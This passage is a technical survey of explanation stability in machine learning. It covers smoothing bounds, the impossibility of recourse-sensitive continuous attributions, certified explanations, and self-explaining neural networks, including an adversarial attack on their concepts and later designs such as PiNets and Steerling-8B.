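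where the numerator is the largest gradient the model has anywhere. The theorem as printed has $2\sigma$ in the denominator, but that is too strong. For $f(x) = |x|$ the largest gradient is 1, and the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, which exceeds $0.5/\sigma$. The proof loses a factor of two, and restoring it gives the formula above.

Smoothing works well on the wavy line from earlier. The line's gradient never exceeds 2, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound is 20, and the smoothed gradient is almost exactly 1 everywhere. The guarantee does not cover random forests, whose jumps have no finite gradient. Some noise also remains when the number of samples is limited. In the researchers' experiments, SmoothGrad stabilized after about 200 samples, and C-LIME needed more.

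A wider $\sigma$ gives a more stable explanation, but it describes a larger region and may be less faithful to the individual case. Myana and colleagues tested explanations by restoring an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how fast the model's confidence returned. SmoothGrad came last of the six methods in this test on all six networks.

### When advice has to jump

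Stability is sometimes impossible when explanations are used for *recourse*, which means telling people how they could change an unwelcome decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution recourse sensitive if the user can get a good enough result by moving in the direction it points, within the distance they are able to move. They proved that for any reasonable way of measuring the user's benefit, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method with a finite Lipschitz bound is continuous, so it cannot be recourse sensitive for that model.

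Their example, inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, is a website that checks whether a profile picture has enough contrast. Each picture is reduced to one number $x$, the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. Suppose the website accepts a picture if $x^2$ is at least 0.25, and a user can change $x$ by at most 0.6.

- At $x = -0.2$, the user can reach −0.5 by darkening the background but cannot reach 0.5, so the attribution must be negative.
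- At $x = 0.2$, only lightening the background works, so the attribution must be positive.
- Between −0.1 and 0.1, either change works.

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. At that point it indicates no change, although two changes would work. SmoothGrad, which is continuous, fails in this way because its attribution for $x^2$ is $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

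The theorem shows that such models exist, and a squared term is enough to produce one, so they are probably common. Linear models are not affected. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving the user a set of options, here both darkening and lightening, which need not jump in the same way. The result matters less to someone who wants to know what the model relied on rather than get advice.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a different conflict arises when two features carry the same information. Equally good models may rely on either feature, so a ranking of the two that stays the same across models is no more accurate than chance for any one model.

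### Certificates and newer measures

Searching for similar inputs with very different explanations can show that an explanation is unstable, but failing to find any doesn't prove that it is stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) give a pixel-by-pixel guarantee of stability that holds with 99.9% confidence in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. Mark the top $K$% of pixels in an attribution map as important and the rest as unimportant.
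2. Repeat this for 100 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation 0.15.
3. Certify a pixel if its label is the same in more than 75% of noisy copies, allowing for sampling error. Otherwise, give it no label.

The certified labels of this smoothed map cannot change under any alteration of the image with a total length below 0.10. This limit is very small, since changing a single pixel value by 0.10 reaches it, whereas the 2018 search could change every pixel by that much.

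Even so, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients received certificates for close to 0% of pixels when the researchers applied them to the input image. The best method was RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the resulting scores. RISE is a perturbation method, so the 2018 finding against perturbation methods does not hold for all of them. Uninformative explanations can also receive many certificates. Gradients taken at the last layer of one network produced maps that were nearly constant grids, which received many certificates but located the right object no better than chance.

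Myana and colleagues changed integrated gradients itself. At each step along the path from the baseline to the image, their method divides the change in output among all the pixels, with larger shares for pixels with larger gradients. A setting called the temperature controls how even the shares are. On ResNet101, the method cut the raw ratio by a factor of about 8,000 compared with integrated gradients, but the relative ratio by a factor of only 28. A difference in scale probably explains much of the first reduction. Spreading attributions more evenly also tends to lower the relative ratio, because adding the same constant to every attribution makes the explanation larger without making it change more. The maps do still contain information, since they matched the best rival methods on tests of faithfulness and were better on average at outlining the object in the picture.

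Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use a different test that avoids both units and gradients. They keep the input fixed, show the model only the features that an explanation selects, and measure how often the prediction stays the same when they reveal a few more. In one photograph, the patches chosen by LIME were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". About 150 random trials are enough to estimate how often the prediction stays the same to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. This tests whether the selected evidence is sufficient, as a rationale is meant to be, but not whether a similar photograph would get a similar explanation.

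Another approach is to make the model smoother. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, its exact SHAP values change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit, where $d$ is the number of features. With nine features and $L = 0.5$, the bound is 3. When they retrained a neural network with a penalty on abrupt changes in its output, the SHAP explanations of neighbouring points became more alike.

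## Self-explaining neural networks: a linear model whose coefficients change with the input

Penalizing abrupt changes can make an ordinary network's explanations more stable, but a separate tool such as SHAP still has to produce them. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which needs no such tool. They started from a linear model, which is already interpretable, and made it more flexible in three steps.

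### Three steps from a linear model

The first step lets the coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, x_i$$

A deep network takes the whole input and outputs the coefficients $\theta(x)$, so each case gets its own linear formula. In the flu example, fever could have a larger coefficient for a patient who also has a cough.

Because the coefficients can change with the input, they can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity*, give an example where the true relationship is $y = x_1 + 3x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, $y$ is 14. A network can output 14 with the correct coefficients, 1 and 3, or with 7 and 0, because 7 × 2 is also 14. Someone reading the second pair would conclude that $x_2$ has no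 effect.

The second step replaces raw features with *concepts*, higher-level features such as a diagonal stroke. People don't recognise a digit pixel by pixel, and a list of 784 pixel weights is hard to read. A function $h(x)$ turns the input into a short list of numbers, each measuring how strongly one concept is present.

The third step replaces the sum with a more general function $g$ that combines the contributions $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. In their experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola always used a plain sum, which gives

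$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

If the diagonal-stroke concept has a value of 0.8 and a coefficient of 5 for the label "seven", it adds 4 to the score for that label. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values with their coefficients for the predicted label.

To count as self-explaining, a model has to meet five conditions:

1. Each concept's contribution enters the output separately, without interacting with the others.
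2. Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
3. Near any input, the coefficients change by at most $L$ times the change in the concepts, for some finite $L$.
4. A person can understand the concepts.
5. There are only a few of them.

The choice of $g$ determines whether the first two conditions hold, and a plain sum meets both. The third requires a penalty during training. The last two depend on the application.

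### Learning the concepts

Sometimes an expert can supply the concepts. Doctors, for example, already look at how rugged or elongated tissue is when they examine a possible tumour. When no such concepts are available, SENN learns its own along with the rest of the model.

A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the concept values alone, and training penalises the error to keep the concepts from discarding too much information. The encoder and decoder together form an *autoencoder*. A sparsity penalty encourages the model to describe each input with only a few concepts. To show what a concept means, SENN displays its prototypes, the training examples with the highest values for that concept.

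The prototypes are not used in training, so they may have nothing in common that a person could name. In one model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpreted one concept as diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, and another as stylised twos. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) tested this more systematically by correlating each of a SENN's five concepts with four human-defined shapes. Three concepts matched a vertical line, a horizontal line and a loop. The other two matched none of the four shapes well, though they could correspond to something else.

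### The stability penalty

Suppose the coefficients were constants. The input would then affect the output only through the concepts, and the chain rule would give $\nabla f(x) = \theta^\top J_h(x)$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. In a SENN the coefficients also vary, so the two sides can differ. The penalty is the size of the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \|\nabla f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\|$$

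Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty plus $\xi$ times the concept-learning loss. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ can be written as $\theta(x)\cdot x$ with $\theta(x) = x$. At $x = 3$ the stated coefficient is 3 but the true slope is 6, so the penalty is 3. A reader who relied on the coefficient would expect the output to rise from 9 to 9.3 at $x = 3.1$, but it rises to 9.61. The penalty also detects the false coefficients 7 and 0. The true slopes are 1 and 3, so the penalty is $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2}$, or about 6.7.

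The penalty can be zero while the coefficients are unstable. The function $f(x) = \|x\|$, the distance of a point from the origin, can be written as $\theta(x)^\top x$ with $\theta(x) = x/\|x\|$. The gradient of $f$ is also $x/\|x\|$, so the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient does not exist. Yet the coefficients are (1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) at (−0.01, 0). The points are 0.02 apart and the coefficients are 2 apart, a ratio of 100.

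Both pairs of coefficients are accurate, since the function slopes in opposite directions on the two sides. The penalty makes the stated coefficients agree with the model's slopes, but it does not stop the slopes from changing quickly. Away from the origin, the third condition doesn't prevent this either, because it lets $L$ be different at every point and sets no upper limit on it. Only experiments can show whether training produces such functions.

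### Accuracy, faithfulness and stability

SENN lost little accuracy in the 2018 tests. On MNIST it classified 99.11% of test digits correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty the researchers tried. On COMPAS it reached 82.02% using the raw features, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par for models of that size. These are small problems, and the researchers named larger image datasets, speech and language as the next step.

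The explanations sometimes helped find the cause of an error. One CIFAR-10 model labelled a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed one feature or concept at a time by setting its coefficient to zero, then compared the drop in the predicted label's probability with the coefficient's original value. They ran this test on small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, with LIME and SHAP for comparison, and on MNIST with learnt concepts. Removing a concept this way avoids giving the network an unnatural image, as blacking out pixels does.

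But the test is partly circular, because the model computes its output from those same coefficients. With the false pair 7 and 0, setting the first coefficient to zero lowers the output by 14, and setting the second to zero changes nothing. The drops match the coefficients perfectly, even though $x_2$ accounts for 12 of the 14 in the true relationship. Zeroing a coefficient also leaves the others unchanged, whereas if a stroke were really missing from an image, the network would compute new coefficients for all the concepts.

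The evidence on stability is better. On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, stronger penalties made the coefficients more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat, although a mild penalty often improved accuracy. The researchers also compared two COMPAS defendants whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The model trained with the penalty gave them more consistent explanations than the model trained without it.

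Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then used the local Lipschitz estimate to compare SENN with the post-hoc methods. For one handwritten seven, they report scores of 6.23 for LIME, between 0.91 and 1.66 for five other methods, and 0.01 for SENN on their conference poster.

That gap is hard to interpret because the formula uses different units for different methods. It divides the change in coefficients by the distance between *concepts* for a SENN with learnt concepts, but divides the change in attributions by the distance between *inputs* for the other methods. Suppose a perturbation moves the pixels by 1, the concepts by 50 and the coefficients by 0.5. SENN's score is then 0.5 / 50 = 0.01, but under the other methods' rule it would be 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

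The comparison on the UCI tables avoids this problem because SENN used the raw features there, so distance was measured the same way for every method. SENN was still substantially more stable than LIME and SHAP. It probably also faced a more thorough search for bad cases, since the researchers could follow its gradients towards the worst neighbour, whereas for LIME and SHAP they had to rely on a limited number of queries.

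### An attack on the concepts

Dividing by the distance between concepts also hides a more serious failure. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) used the original code to train a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST. They searched for a small perturbation, at most 0.3 per pixel, that would bring the concept values of an image of a nine close to those of a two. A second term in the search kept the predicted label the same.

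The attack moved the image's concepts close to those of the two, though the altered image still looked like a nine and the model still classified it as a nine. The coefficients barely changed. Across the test set, the attack typically moved an image's concepts closer to those of a different digit than they had originally been to those of the nearest example of the same digit.

SENN's own stability score cannot detect this because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so a large change in the concepts lowers the score. If the coefficients move by 0.1 and the concepts by 10, the score is 0.01, which looks very stable. An explanation consists of both concepts and coefficients, but the score allows the coefficients to change more whenever the concepts change more.

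The researchers also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network that classifies a digit by its distance from 15 learnt prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so its stability score is zero, the best possible. Before the attack, the prototype nearest to one image of a two was also a two, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a zero, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a two.

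Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash proposed two remedies. The first is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. The second is to require the concepts to be stable with respect to the input, which would close the gap in the definition. If the concepts change by at most $M$ per unit of input and the coefficients by at most $L$ per unit of concept, then the coefficients change by at most $L \times M$ per unit of input, so there is a limit on how fast each part of the explanation can change. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, later developed further attacks on concept-based models and reported that a defence based on adversarial training worked on one synthetic and two real datasets.

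### What is used, and how

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola presented SENN partly as an advance on the 2016 rationale model, which shows what parts of the input the predictor used but not how it used them. The last step in a SENN is a sum that a reader can check by hand.

The coefficients themselves are hard to explain, because the network that computes $\theta(x)$ is deep and the researchers deliberately gave it most of the model's capacity. For CIFAR-10, the concept encoder had two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, while the coefficient network had five with up to 512. A user can see that a diagonal stroke had a coefficient of 5 for one image and −2 for another, but not why the coefficients differ.

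In the 2019 attack, the altered nine had roughly the concepts of a two but the coefficients of a nine, and the model classified it as a nine. This suggests that, at least in that example, the classification depended mostly on the coefficients, which come from a network that nobody can read.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that SENN combines two black boxes, one for the concepts and one for the coefficients. An ordinary network also ends with a weighted sum of learnt features, but its weights are fixed, so it has only one black box. They therefore question SENN's added value.

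The stability penalty is more useful than this criticism implies. When the penalty is close to zero, a coefficient approximates how the output responds to a small change in the concept, and a user can rely on that approximation without knowing how the network computed the coefficient. But an ordinary network's final weights give the same information about its last-layer features, so SENN has an advantage only if its concepts are easier to understand. The evidence for that is a handful of prototypes and the partial match in *Concept Activation Regions*.

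### Later self-explaining networks

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps SENN's original design, including the three-part loss, and applies it to a system that learns to allocate a mobile network's capacity. Other researchers have given up learnt concepts, which removes one of the two black boxes.

Hammer and colleagues did this for tabular data. They started from the interpretable mesomorphic network, a 2024 design with the form of a SENN on raw features. Its training objective penalises the total size of the coefficients, which can make false explanations more likely. In the example with an answer of 14, the correct coefficients have a total size of 4, but the pair 0 and 3.5 gives the same answer with a total of only 3.5. For one case in a synthetic test, the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905, but the 2024 design gave −0.005 and 0.009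 and put almost the entire prediction into the constant term. Its predictions in the test were still nearly as accurate as the noise in the data allowed.

Hammer and colleagues considered the 2018 penalty as a remedy but rejected it, because gradients are noisy and computing them inside the training objective is expensive. Their replacement works with nearby points instead:

1. Pick a training case and a neighbour with the same label, and create an artificial case at a random position between them.
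2. Predict the output for the artificial case using the first case's coefficients.
3. Penalise the squared difference from the network's actual output there.

This brought the stated slopes to 0.656 and 0.913 and barely changed accuracy. It can also detect that the coefficients of $\|x\|$ flip, because the coefficients at (0.01, 0) predict −0.01 at (−0.01, 0), where the true value is 0.01.

On seven real datasets, the new penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.808 to 0.818. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.829. Logistic regression averaged 0.820, so it predicted just as well as the model with the new penalty. It is also simpler to explain, because its coefficients are the same for every input.

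Images are a better test of whether varying coefficients help, because a linear model on pixels is weak. Lobet and Chiaromonte built PiNets, which multiply each pixel by its own coefficient and add up the results. They tested several versions on detecting triangles in artificial pictures of squares, circles and triangles. A version that computed the coefficients with a simple final layer was accurate, but its coefficients located the triangles barely better than chance. Versions with a decoder that preserves the layout of the image located them much better. Before the researchers tuned a cut-off for each method, these versions also outlined the triangles better than Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. After tuning, PiNets needed extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM.

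PiNets can also learn from very coarse labels. The researchers trained one on satellite images labelled only with the number of flooded pixels, and its coefficients produced a usable flood map. The map's overlap with hand-drawn maps of the water was 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on the hand-drawn maps. The method suits floods well because the total is a sum over pixels. Pixels are a less natural unit for explaining most photographs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had moved away from them because people do not think in pixels.

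The largest model in this line keeps the concepts but takes their meanings from labelled text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. An automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

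Steerling-8B shows that additive explanations are feasible for tasks far more complex than recognizing handwritten digits, but its 33,000 concepts are far more than the few that SENN requires. The concept labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A user would misunderstand this concept's contribution to the output even though its numerical value would be correct. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, since the network that produces the concept values remains opaque.

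Researchers still explain the largest models mainly post hoc. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which researchers take trained models apart and inspect their internal activations.
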